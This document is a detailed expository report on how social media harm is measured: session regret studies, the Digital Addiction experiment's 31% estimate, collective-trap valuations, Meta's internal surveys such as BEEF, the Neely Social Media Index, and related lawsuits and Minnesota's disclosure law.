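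Two-thirds of the sessions that began with an intention to communicate included another activity, but the other activity added only 0.15 points of regret. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who had messaged a friend as planned felt satisfied with the session even if they browsed afterwards. The comparison may understate the effect, because a single screenshot of another activity was enough for a session to count as including one, whether the user glanced at the feed or scrolled for half an hour.

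These results suggest that platforms miss useful information when they ask only about the item on the screen. The same cooking video may be a pleasant break for someone who chose to relax, while someone avoiding an essay may regret watching it. A platform that knew why people had opened the app could distinguish the two cases.

### Intended time and actual time

Ahmed and colleagues studied whether people regret long sessions or sessions that last longer than they intended. Their 21 participants were 18 to 33 years old and mostly students at one university. For a week, each person wore a smartwatch and used a phone with software that detected when they closed one of 12 social media apps. A notification then invited them to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they regretted the session and how meaningful it had been. They were also asked how the time they spent compared with what they had intended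 before the session started, with answers from "much less" to "much more" time.

Half of the sessions were on Instagram. The median session lasted 1.4 minutes, but a few very long ones raised the average to 6.1.

| | Correlation with regret | Rise in regret per SD, considered alone | Rise in regret per SD, considered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending more time than intended | 0.48 | 0.76 points | 0.72 points |
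| Length of session | 0.20 | 0.36 points | 0.18 points |
| Meaningfulness | −0.18 | | |

Judging by the correlations, the gap between intended and actual time accounts for about 23% of the variation in regret, while session length accounts for 4%. Length explained little beyond what the gap already explained. A person may regret ten minutes of scrolling if they meant to check one message, yet not regret an hour-long video call with a friend.

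One would expect this from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which only the unwanted part of a session does harm. In that model, the harm also depends on what else the person could have done with the time, and Ahmed and colleagues found some evidence for this too. Regret was 0.30 points higher for sessions between midnight and 10 am than for others of the same length, perhaps because people could have been sleeping instead. It was 0.18 points higher when people had just been using a productivity app, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out no effect.

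However, the comparison between the gap and length is not entirely fair. The phone measured length, while people reported both the gap and their regret in the same short survey. Someone in a bad mood might give high answers to both questions, and someone who regretted a session might conclude that they must have meant to leave sooner. Asking people as they open the app how long they plan to stay would avoid this problem, though it might make them stick to the plan.

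Because regret is only weakly linked to meaningfulness, a platform that asks whether a video was meaningful can't assume that it is also measuring regret. A person may find two minutes of silly videos at a bus stop meaningless without regretting them, or may regret watching a serious documentary at 2 am even though it was meaningful.

Ahmed and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.01) between regret and how long after a session people answered. They excluded answers given more than 60 minutes after a session, so the result doesn't show what people would have said the next day. People also chose when to answer.

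### Predicting regret before a session starts

Ahmed and colleagues then tried to predict which sessions people would regret, using only information from before they opened the app. Such predictions could let a phone show a reminder at the right moment. They counted a session as regretful if its rating was above that person's median, which was true of 495 of the 1,445 sessions. The phone data included the time of day, recent screen time and how often the person had been switching apps, and the watch recorded heart rate, skin temperature and movement.

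| Information used | AUC for people the model had data on | AUC for new people |
|---|---|---|
| Phone only | 0.732 | 0.536 |
| Phone and watch | 0.740 | 0.555 |

The model's predictions for new people were barely better than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5. It did better on average for people in its training data, but it reached an AUC of 0.70 for only 5 of the 19 participants with usable watch data. Including the watch data barely changed the average AUC.

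Even the better results probably overstate how well the model would work in practice. Ahmed and colleagues trained it on a random 70% of each person's sessions and tested it on the rest, so sessions from the same day could appear in both sets. Two of the most useful inputs were the previous day's screen time and step count, which are the same for every session on a given day. The model could therefore use them to recognise a day on which the person had already reported a lot of regret. A fairer test would train the model on the first five days and test it on the last two.

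In this study, the difference between people's plans and their behaviour best explained their regret. A platform would have more data than a phone because it records what people watched, but neither can record a plan that people keep to themselves.

### Estimating how much use is unwanted

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how much less people would use their phones if they could follow their own plans, which people's regrets don't show. Their experiment ran from March to July 2020. They recruited American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and analysed data from the 1,933 who completed the study. Software on each person's Android phone recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, this averaged 153 minutes a day.

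The experiment produced several kinds of evidence about self-control. Every three weeks, the researchers reminded people of their recent use, asked them to predict their future use, and offered a cash reward for predictions within 15 minutes of their actual use. People who got neither of the treatments described below still underestimated their use by about 6 minutes a day.

A randomly chosen 60% of participants could set a daily time limit for each app, which took effect the next day. The researchers guided them through the process, but setting limits was optional and unpaid. Most could extend a limit once they reached it, usually after a delay of up to 20 minutes. Over 12 weeks, access to this tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day. In the last three weeks, 78% of the group still had limits low enough to restrict their usual use. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the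 tool for three weeks.

Separately, a random quarter of participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps. These participants knew about the payments three weeks before they began, and the payments lasted three weeks.

| Period | Change in daily use compared with unpaid participants |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before the payments | −5 minutes |
| Three weeks with payments | −56 minutes |
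| First three weeks after | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

People still used the apps less after the payments ended, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. If people had just postponed their scrolling, they would have used the apps more once the payments stopped.

### From 24 minutes to 31%

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model with two forces. *Temptation* makes people use the apps more than they would have chosen in advance, and *habit* means that more use today leads to more use tomorrow.

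The payments show how much use responds to cost. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day. If the relationship is a straight line, every dollar per hour cuts it by

56 ÷ 2.50 = 22.4 minutes

The limits can then put a price on temptation. In their first three weeks, they reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, so a charge of

24.3 ÷ 22.4 = $1.09 an hour

would have had the same effect. In the model, people act in the moment as if an hour in these apps were worth $1.09 more than they thought it was worth beforehand. The same calculation for their wrong predictions (6.13 ÷ 22.4) gives $0.27. People therefore seem to foresee about three-quarters of their temptation and miss the rest.

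The next step accounts for habit. Daily use fell by 56 minutes during the payments and by 19 minutes in the following three weeks, so each minute of daily use leads to about 0.34 minutes of extra daily use in the next three-week period. By the model's estimate, about 30% of this effect carries over from each period to the next, so the same minute adds about 0.10 minutes in the period after that, then 0.03, and so on. These additions total about 0.49 minutes.

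Someone who permanently overcame temptation would therefore save 24.3 minutes a day at once, and more as the habit weakened. If D is the total daily reduction in the long run, then

D = 24.3 + 0.49 × D

D = 24.3 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 48 minutes

This is 31% of 153 minutes and the source of the claim that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The experiment measured only the first 24 minutes, or 16%. The rest is the model's estimate of how much further use would fall as habits faded.

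The experiment's results cast some doubt on that second half. If habits worked as the model assumes, the figures above imply that the effect of the limits would have grown from 24 minutes to just over 40 by the last three weeks. Instead, it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Until someone runs a longer experiment, 16% is the safer figure for what a practical tool can achieve, and 31% is an estimate of what perfect self-control would do.

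Other assumptions may make the estimate too low. The calculation assumes the limits removed all temptation, but people could often extend them. If participants had kept strictly to their limits, their original use would have fallen by 53 minutes a day, more than twice the actual reduction. Most of the researchers' alternative calculations also gave an effect larger than 31%, as did weighting the sample to look more like the American population.

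Participants might have answered or acted as they thought the researchers wanted. This could explain why people set limits during a survey that encouraged them to match their limits to their stated ideals, but it explains less well why most kept those limits for weeks after the last survey.

A deeper assumption is that the plans people make in advance are what they really want. The limits show that an earlier decision conflicts with a later one, but the experiment can't show that the earlier one was right. Infante and colleagues raise the same objection about a worker who chooses an apple or a Mars bar a week ahead. People's willingness to pay for limits does help, because it shows that they took the earlier decision seriously.

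### Did the survey answers agree?

The experiment also allows a rare comparison between what people say about their use and what they do when given the means to change it. At the start, 42% of participants said they used their smartphone the right amount, and almost nobody said "too little". The rest said they used it too much, and would ideally have used it 34% less on average. Across all participants, the average ideal reduction was about a fifth.

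That figure covers all phone use, while the limits mainly affected the six apps, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, the answers to a simple retrospective question were of the same order as the 16% reduction from the limits. People who said they wanted to cut down more also tended to set tighter limits and to value them more highly. Answers to questions about overuse therefore seem to be informative, even though people are poor at estimating how many minutes they spend.

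The treatments changed people's answers. The further reduction people wanted in their phone use shrank by about 9 percentage points with the payments and about 5 with the limits. Both groups were less likely to report losing sleep because of their phone or using it longer than intended. Their general well-being changed less, rising by 0.09 SD with the payments and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 SD with the limits, mainly because people could concentrate better. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness or life satisfaction. A platform that measured only general well-being might have concluded that the limits did nothing, although people had kept using them voluntarily.

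People can overuse the apps this much and still be better off with them. The minutes they gave up apparently made little difference to them, since a payment of $2.50 an hour was enough to cut their use by 39%. In a simplified calculation that ignores long-term effects, the loss from temptation is about 22 cents a day per person. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) puts this loss at about $20 billion a year for all American users, and compares it with estimates that a single platform provides its American users with benefits worth $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

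Individuals also differ widely from these averages. In the brief, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants, and for more than 100 minutes for 13%. The experiment took place early in the Covid-19 pandemic, before short videos became so common, so the figures may be different now. It also included nobody under 18.

### When people would rather nobody had the app

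Perfect self-control would not solve every problem with social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied whether people use an app mainly because others do. In experiments with real money at stake, they measured how much American college students valued TikTok and Instagram.

Researchers usually value a free app by finding out how much they would have to pay someone to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By this measure, both apps benefited the students. But people who leave an app that all their friends use may feel excluded, so part of the payment compensates them for being left out. When Bursztyn and colleagues accounted for this, the estimated benefit of each app became negative.

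An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a student's social life is worth $100 a month to her if nobody has the app. Its value falls to $90 if everybody has the app, including her, because her friends spend their evenings looking at their phones. It falls to $50 if everybody except her has the app.

| Who has the app | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $100 |
| Everybody | $90 |
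| Everybody except her | $50 |

A user might want at least $40 to quit an app alone, yet be willing to pay up to $10 for nobody to have it. By the standard measure, the app benefits her by $40. Everyone in her position will keep using the app even though they would all prefer a world without it. Bursztyn and colleagues report that, for each platform they studied, a large share of active users preferred that it not exist.

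This student has no self-control problem. Opening the app is her best choice given what her friends do, and she would still make it after thinking it over calmly for a week. She may enjoy each video and honestly say it was worth her time. She may not regret the session, since the alternative was being left out for the evening. She also returns every day, so the problem won't show up in retention either.

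To detect it, researchers have to ask people about a situation that no individual can choose, for example "would you prefer a world in which nobody at your university used this app?" This is harder to answer than a question about a video, because people have to imagine how their friends would behave. The answers are also of little use to a platform in ranking posts. They are mainly useful for showing that high satisfaction with individual items doesn't prove that the app as a whole makes its users better off.

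The evidence covers only two apps and comes from college students, who may mind being left out more than older adults do. It also supports remedies that, unlike time limits, let people act together. Allcott and colleagues' brief describes a pledge by American parents not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone.

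### Regret, self-control and addiction

People often use the word "addicted" for any phone habit they dislike, but the studies in this section measured different things.

| | Meaning | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Wishing afterwards that one had avoided a session or cut it short | A rating of the session |
| Self-control problem | Using an app more than one planned or would choose on reflection | Setting limits, underestimating future use |
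| Clinical addiction | Continuing despite harmful consequences, with difficulty controlling the behaviour | A diagnosis based on symptoms and harm |

Regret, self-control problems and addiction can each occur without the others. Someone who watches one film, as planned, may regret it because it was bad. Someone who scrolls for twenty minutes longer than intended every night has a self-control problem but may not mind much. Neither has a clinical addiction unless they keep watching or scrolling despite serious harm.

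The DSM-5, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but has no such entry for social media. Allcott and colleagues use the economists' definition of addiction, which requires only a habit combined with a self-control problem. By that definition, almost anyone who regularly checks their phone more than they would like is somewhat addicted. Allcott and colleagues' estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use therefore doesn't mean that 31% of users are addicts.

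Questionnaires about symptoms can also exaggerate addiction, depending on how researchers count the answers. In *Digital Addiction*, 41% of participants said they often or always experienced at least one of nine signs of more serious addiction, such as trying and failing to cut down. But each sign applied to only 11% of participants on average. If the signs had been unrelated, 65% would have had at least one. The share of people with at least one symptom depends heavily on how many symptoms are listed, so it is a poor measure of how many people are addicted.

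Anderson and Wood (2025) found that many Instagram users who described themselves as addicted did not show the symptoms of addiction. A platform or newspaper that asks "are you addicted to Instagram?" will therefore overestimate how many users are addicted if it treats every "yes" as a clinical case.

One explanation is that people mistake a strong habit for an addiction. Ahmed and colleagues describe research in which notifications and app icons cue people to open an app automatically. Someone who opens Instagram without deciding to may conclude that they are addicted, when turning off notifications or moving the icon might be enough to break the habit.

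Users without clinical symptoms may still be unhappy with how much time they spend, and with good reason. In the 2026 brief's model, self-control problems account for more than an hour of daily use for about a third of participants. That may not harm their health or jobs, but they could reasonably want the time back. For a platform that wants to know whether its feed serves people well, "do you use this more than you would like?" is a better question than "are you addicted?", because people can answer it without diagnosing themselves.

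The distinction now matters in court. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages, in the first of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to reach trial. Allcott and colleagues point out that a feature can increase use because people enjoy it or because they can't resist it, and they call it addictive only if people choosing in advance would rather not have it. Researchers could test a feature such as autoplay by asking people on Sunday whether they want it off for the coming week, then applying their choice. If people who watch more with autoplay keep choosing to turn it off, it is probably tempting them. If they keep it on, they may like it, though some will underestimate how long it will keep them watching.

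## What large surveys of users show

The diary studies followed a few dozen people closely. A platform can ask hundreds of thousands of users a shorter set of questions about their experiences there over the past week or month. The answers do little to help rank one post above another, but they show how common bad experiences are. Since 2023, they have also been used as evidence in court.

### What Meta's TRIPS survey measures

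Cunningham and colleagues describe an ongoing Meta survey called TRIPS ("tracking reach of integrity problems survey"). It asks people on Facebook and Instagram whether they experienced problems such as bullying and harassment, nudity, inflammatory material, misinformation, impersonation, and links to outside pages with too many ads in the previous seven days. The survey measures the percentage of users who report each problem.

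Meta also measures harmful content without surveying users, by estimating the share of all views that went to posts that break its rules. It calls this share prevalence. Its first prevalence figures for bullying and harassment, covering July to September 2021, were 14 to 15 of every 10,000 views on Facebook and 5 to 6 of every 10,000 on Instagram (Texas Public Radio, 2021).

Those numbers look tiny, but a view is a small unit. Suppose someone sees 100 Instagram posts a day, or 700 a week, and 5.5 in every 10,000 contain bullying. If such posts turn up at random, the chance of seeing at least one in a week is

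1 − (1 − 0.00055)^700 ≈ 0.32

or 32%. Prevalence can therefore be a few hundredths of a percent while a third of users run into the problem every week. A large gap between the two measures doesn't prove that either is wrong.

Some of the gap does come from harm that classifiers miss. Classifiers lack context, such as the history between two people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that they also make mistakes, and that users define harassment differently from platforms. Surveys can also measure how bad an experience was. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes to the app had not made bullying less common, but that people with the changes reported less severe bullying than people without them. A count of rule-breaking posts would probably have shown no improvement.

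Prevalence also depends on the judgement of the people who label the posts. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Meta said prevalence had risen for bullying on Facebook and for nudity and violent content on both apps, largely because it had changed how it trained reviewers.

Users make different mistakes from classifiers. Someone may call a true story misinformation because they dislike it, and someone who believes a false story won't report it. Survey answers are therefore a poor measure of how much misinformation people see. They are more reliable for unwanted contact, because the recipient of a message is the best judge of whether they wanted it.

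### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

The best-known survey of this kind is Instagram's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF. From 27 June to 8 July 2021, Arturo Béjar, who had led online safety work at the company, asked almost 240,000 users about 22 kinds of harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that obtained a copy, published some of the results in *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*.

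In the previous seven days, 30.3% of users had seen what they considered misinformation, 25.3% had witnessed hate, 11.9% had received unwanted sexual advances and 6.7% had seen self-harm content. Those who had encountered hate, self-harm content or unwanted advances said it had happened three or four times on average. The survey also asked whether other people's posts on Instagram had *ever* made users feel worse about themselves, and 19.2% said yes.

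| Age | Reported at least one harm in the past seven days |
|---|---|
| 13–15 | 54.1% |
| 16–17 | 57.3% |
| 35–44 | 43.5% |
| 45 and over | 31.2% |

CCDH concludes that children suffer disproportionately, but it gives no figures for people aged 18 to 34. More than half of all users reported at least one harm, while both older groups were well below half, so young adults may have reported harm at about the same rate as teenagers. The figures are better evidence of a difference between younger and older users than of one between children and adults.

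BEEF also asked where on Instagram each harm happened, and people could choose more than one place. Of those who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% named direct messages, as did 60.1% of those who had been bullied. Better feed ranking would do little to reduce either harm. Feeling worse about oneself was more closely tied to recommendations and friends' posts. Of those affected, 40.9% named Feed or Stories, and 36.3% named Search or Explore. To address this, teams at Instagram had already proposed limiting how much beauty and fashion content from influencers people saw.

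Some of these experiences also affect engagement. More than half of the people who felt worse about themselves said they had closed the app afterwards, and 56% said the experience had discouraged them from posting. A platform's logs would record the shorter session and the missing post, but not the reason for either.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that the survey covered Instagram users worldwide, so the results don't describe any one country, and that it didn't precisely define an unwanted advance. The missing definition matters for measuring how often users break Meta's rules, because people may have counted anything from a clumsy compliment to a threat. It matters less for Béjar's question, which was how many people had an experience they didn't want. Béjar argued that the gap between prevalence and the survey answers meant that Meta's definitions were wrong, and that users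 needed a way to report such experiences in the app.

BEEF's large sample doesn't remove bias. People who have just had a bad experience may be more willing to answer, and some respondents will include things that happened more than a week earlier. BEEF is therefore stronger evidence about which harms are more common, and where they happen, than about whether the true figure for unwanted advances is 12% or 9%.

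### How a definition turns 3% into 58%

Facebook's surveys show that estimates of problematic use can depend heavily on how researchers define it. In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), Facebook researchers Cheng, Burke and Davis surveyed about 20,000 American users and estimated that at most 3.1% had a problem. They counted only people who reported both serious effects on their sleep, work or relationships and difficulty controlling their use.

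Two years later, The Wall Street Journal reported from leaked documents that Facebook's researchers had put the figure at one in eight users worldwide, or about 360 million people. These users described compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. Geography explains only part of the difference, because the internal estimate for the United States was still about 10%.

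The share of users found to have a problem depends on how researchers define one. Suppose that in a survey of 1,000 people, 120 report trouble controlling their use, 80 report serious effects on their lives, and 31 people are in both groups. A researcher who requires both will find that 3.1% have a problem, while one who accepts either will find 16.9%. Counting any effect on their lives, not just serious ones, would raise both figures.

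Plaintiffs suing Meta say something similar happened with the 2019 study. According to their account of internal documents, which TIME reported in November 2025, the survey of 20,000 people found severe problems in 3.1% of users and mild ones in another 55%. The published paper reported only the severe group. Neither 3.1% nor the combined 58% is the true rate, because each depends on how severe a problem must be to count. The smaller figure is closer to what would worry a doctor, though neither is a clinical diagnosis, and the larger is closer to the ordinary complaint that people use the app more than they would like. A company that publishes only one of these figures should also report how many people fell just short of the threshold.

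Cheng, Burke and Davis also found that people with problematic use rated Facebook as *more* valuable to them than other users did. People can therefore value a platform highly and still have serious trouble controlling their use of it, and a survey that asked only about value would have missed that.

### The Neely Social Media Index

Companies choose which of their own surveys to publish and ask different questions, so outsiders can't use these surveys to compare platforms. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California has tried to fix this by asking the same questions about every platform. According to the center, its survey follows a nationally representative panel of American adults over time, drawn from the Understanding America Study. The center's *Social Media Index* (2023) reports that the first wave, in spring 2023, had 1,965 respondents.

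People answer four questions about their past 28 days on each service they use. The questions cover negative experiences, content that is bad for the world (for example, misleading, hateful or needlessly divisive posts), meaningful connection and learning something useful. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge borrowed these questions but asked about the past two weeks.

Cunningham and colleagues say in their workshop paper that the index has replicated many of the comparisons platforms made privately, for example on bad experiences with political content. In *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*, Motyl reports results from six waves, the last of which ran from October 2024 to early January 2025.

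| Experience | Highest rates | Lowest rates | Largest significant changes since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected them negatively | X, Facebook | Pinterest | Nextdoor down |
| Bad for the world | X (33%), Facebook (25%) | Discord, Pinterest | None |
| Meaningful connection | WhatsApp, FaceTime, text messages (all over 50%) | Nextdoor, Pinterest, Reddit, X, YouTube | WhatsApp up 11.6 points |
| Learned something | YouTube (50.9%), Reddit (a statistical tie) | | Reddit up 19.6 points |

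The ranking of platforms depends on the question, so a single satisfaction score would hide differences between them. Pinterest users report the fewest negative experiences, but the platform is also among the worst for meaningful connection, which is unsurprising because it does little to encourage people to talk to each other. YouTube ranks at the top for learning and near the bottom for connection.

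Ranking may not be the cause of the bad results for X and Facebook. Both rank their feeds, while WhatsApp and text messages mostly don't, but people also use these services for different things. Messages from family would probably produce more connection and less outrage than strangers' posts about politics, whatever order they came in.

### Why a trend doesn't identify its cause

Repeated waves avoid part of this problem by comparing a platform with its own past. If Facebook's results improve after it changes its algorithm, differences between Facebook and WhatsApp can't explain the improvement. But changes in the news between waves can also affect the results. In Motyl's earlier *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months*, the most common new topic in people's descriptions of bad experiences was the Israeli invasion of Gaza, which had begun shortly before the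 survey went out. X's users became 9.1 points more likely to say they had learned something useful, but the last wave covered the 2024 presidential election, when many people go to X for political news.

The figures can also change because the users change. Between the first and last waves, X lost more than a quarter of its monthly American adult users. Suppose that 33 of 100 users see content they think is bad for the world. If 25 people leave, including 15 of those 33, the figure falls to 18 out of 75, or 24%, even if the feed hasn't improved. The real figure for X did not fall, so either the people who left were much like those who stayed, or more of those who stayed began to report seeing such content. Since the Neely Center surveys the same people repeatedly, researchers could check which happened by looking only at those who used X throughout.

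The index's samples are also too small to detect a typical ranking change, even if nothing else happened that year. Reddit reaches 15.5% of American adults, which would be about 305 people in a wave the size of the first. Comparing two separate samples of that size gives a margin of error of about 8 points. Even for Instagram, which has far more users, Motyl gives a margin of 4 points for the change in learning. The platforms' own experiments suggest that a ranking change typically moves broad outcomes by less than 0.05 SD, which is about 2 points on a yes-or-no question that a quarter of people answer "yes".

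Motyl says the data can't isolate causes, though he thinks it reasonable to presume that pressure from advertisers, lawsuits and regulators explains some of the improvements. A more convincing test would compare platforms over the same months. If one platform changed its ranking and its users reported fewer bad experiences, while reports on similar platforms stayed the same, world events would be a less likely explanation. The strongest evidence of cause comes from putting the index's questions into a randomised experiment, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did. The index is better suited to helping researchers and regulators decide which platforms to examine.

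### Surveys as evidence in court

In 2023, dozens of American states sued Meta over harm to young users, and the case made internal surveys public. CCDH writes that Meta disclosed its BEEF documents to the states, and that their complaint quotes a presentation on "constant negative comparisons", which affected 66% of teenage girls and 40% of teenage boys on Instagram.

Massachusetts brought its own case that year. Its complaint, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, quotes a 2021 document about hiding like counts: 0.72% of users turned the setting on when they had to do it themselves, while 35% left it on when Instagram turned it on for them. The complaint also refers to 2022 documents in which young people surveyed called changing their notification settings "overwhelming". This evidence makes it harder for a company to argue that it protected users by giving them controls.

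A survey is better evidence of what a company knew than of what its product caused. BEEF can't show that Instagram made a particular girl depressed, because it has no comparison group and covers only one week. But if a company tells the public that harmful content makes up a few hundredths of a percent of views, and one in eight users in its own survey reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in a week, a lawyer can argue that the public statement was misleading without settling whether social media harms mental health.

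New Mexico sued on similar grounds. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of its platforms, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August the judge added $567 million, most of it for treating young people, as CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026) reported. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month. Meta disagrees with the verdict. (A $25 billion penalty that PBS News reported in October 2026 comes from a separate New Mexico case about privacy on Facebook.)

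The other large cases have reached different stages:

- **The states' federal case.** Meta settled on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, California. It agreed to pay up to $18 billion and to change how its platforms work for children. The deal covers 48 states and also ended a separate trial in Tennessee, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Florida refused to join.
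- **The Los Angeles verdict.** The judge declined to overturn the $6 million award against Meta and Google, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The clearest sign of the surveys' legal importance is how prominently the states used them in their complaints. A verdict doesn't show how much weight jurors gave to a survey, and the states' case settled before any ruling on what their surveys proved.

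### Minnesota's disclosure law

Lawsuits make platforms' surveys public years after they were conducted. Minnesota's *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024), which took effect on 1 July 2025, is meant to make platforms publish some of the same information routinely. Part of the act deals directly with the difference between what users do and what they say they want.

The act defines an "expressed preference" as a "freely given, considered, specific, and unambiguous indication" of what a user wants from the platform. A company can't infer one from time spent, comments or reshares, or obtain one through a design that manipulates people. Answering "no" to "do you want to see more posts like this?" would seem to qualify, unlike watching a video to the end. A like is harder to classify, because the law also excludes "similar actions" that people may take on content they consider poor.

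Under the act's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), each platform must explain on its website how it assesses content quality and users' expressed preferences, and how much weight its ranking gives these assessments compared with other signals. YouTube's and Meta's public descriptions of their ranking don't include these weights.

Platforms also have to describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. They must report how each version affected people's viewing of posts that users call high or low quality, posts that do or don't match their expressed preferences, and posts that break the rules. Meta's tests of its interest survey and its return question would both be large enough to be covered. Readers would no longer have to rely on the few experiments that companies choose to publish.

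NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued the day before the law took effect, according to Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025). It compares ranking to a newspaper's editorial judgement and argues that compelled disclosure violates the First Amendment (MediaPost, *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*). NetChoice also says the law would expose trade secrets. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, told the Star Tribune that companies had been secretly testing addictive features on residents.

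NetChoice's page on the case lists its status as "Complaint Filed" and shows no ruling. The legislature has kept the disclosure duties, and from July 2027 its 2026 amendment will also require platforms to explain how they estimate users' ages. NetChoice filed a second suit in April 2026 over a different Minnesota law, which covers mental health warnings.

The trade-secret objection has some merit for exact weights, since publishing them could help spammers as well as competitors. It is weaker for the results of experiments, because a company can report that a change made people see 3% more posts they had called low quality without revealing how to game its feed.

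### The incentive to stop asking

A court can unseal a company's survey of teenagers about unwanted sexual advances only if the company conducted one. Minnesota's law has a similar weakness because it requires platforms to explain how they assess users' preferences but doesn't require them to assess those preferences. A platform that doesn't survey its users therefore has less to disclose than one that surveys them carefully and publishes unfavorable results.

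Meta's reported response to BEEF suggests that the concern is realistic. According to CCDH, Béjar emailed the results to senior executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, who did not reply. Béjar was also allegedly barred from sharing the findings with other employees and had to write about the risks as if they were hypothetical. These allegations come from a campaign group and a whistleblower, and they concern 2021, before the largest lawsuits.

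Platforms still run surveys. Meta announced its interest survey for Reels in January 2026, when several trials were approaching. But that survey helps the company keep its users and is unlikely to embarrass it in court. Companies are most likely to drop questions about bullying, compulsive use and sexual advances, because the answers are more useful to the public than to the business. A company could also keep those questions but narrow the definitions to make the numbers look small.

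However, a company that doesn't know where harassment happens can't fix it, and jurors may think less of a company that chose not to find out. Still, a manager deciding whether to approve next year's survey can see the legal risk more clearly than the benefit.

Lawmakers could remove much of this incentive by requiring every large platform to ask the same few questions and publish the answers. Companies then couldn't look safer by staying silent or choosing a definition that suited them. Independent surveys are a partial substitute, and Motyl says that the Neely team has presented its data to regulators in Europe, Britain and Australia. But the Neely panel includes only adults, while BEEF included users as young as 13. Outside researchers also can't link a person's answers to what the platform showed them, so they can find out that a third of X's users saw something bad for the world, but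 not which posts they saw or why the platform recommended them.
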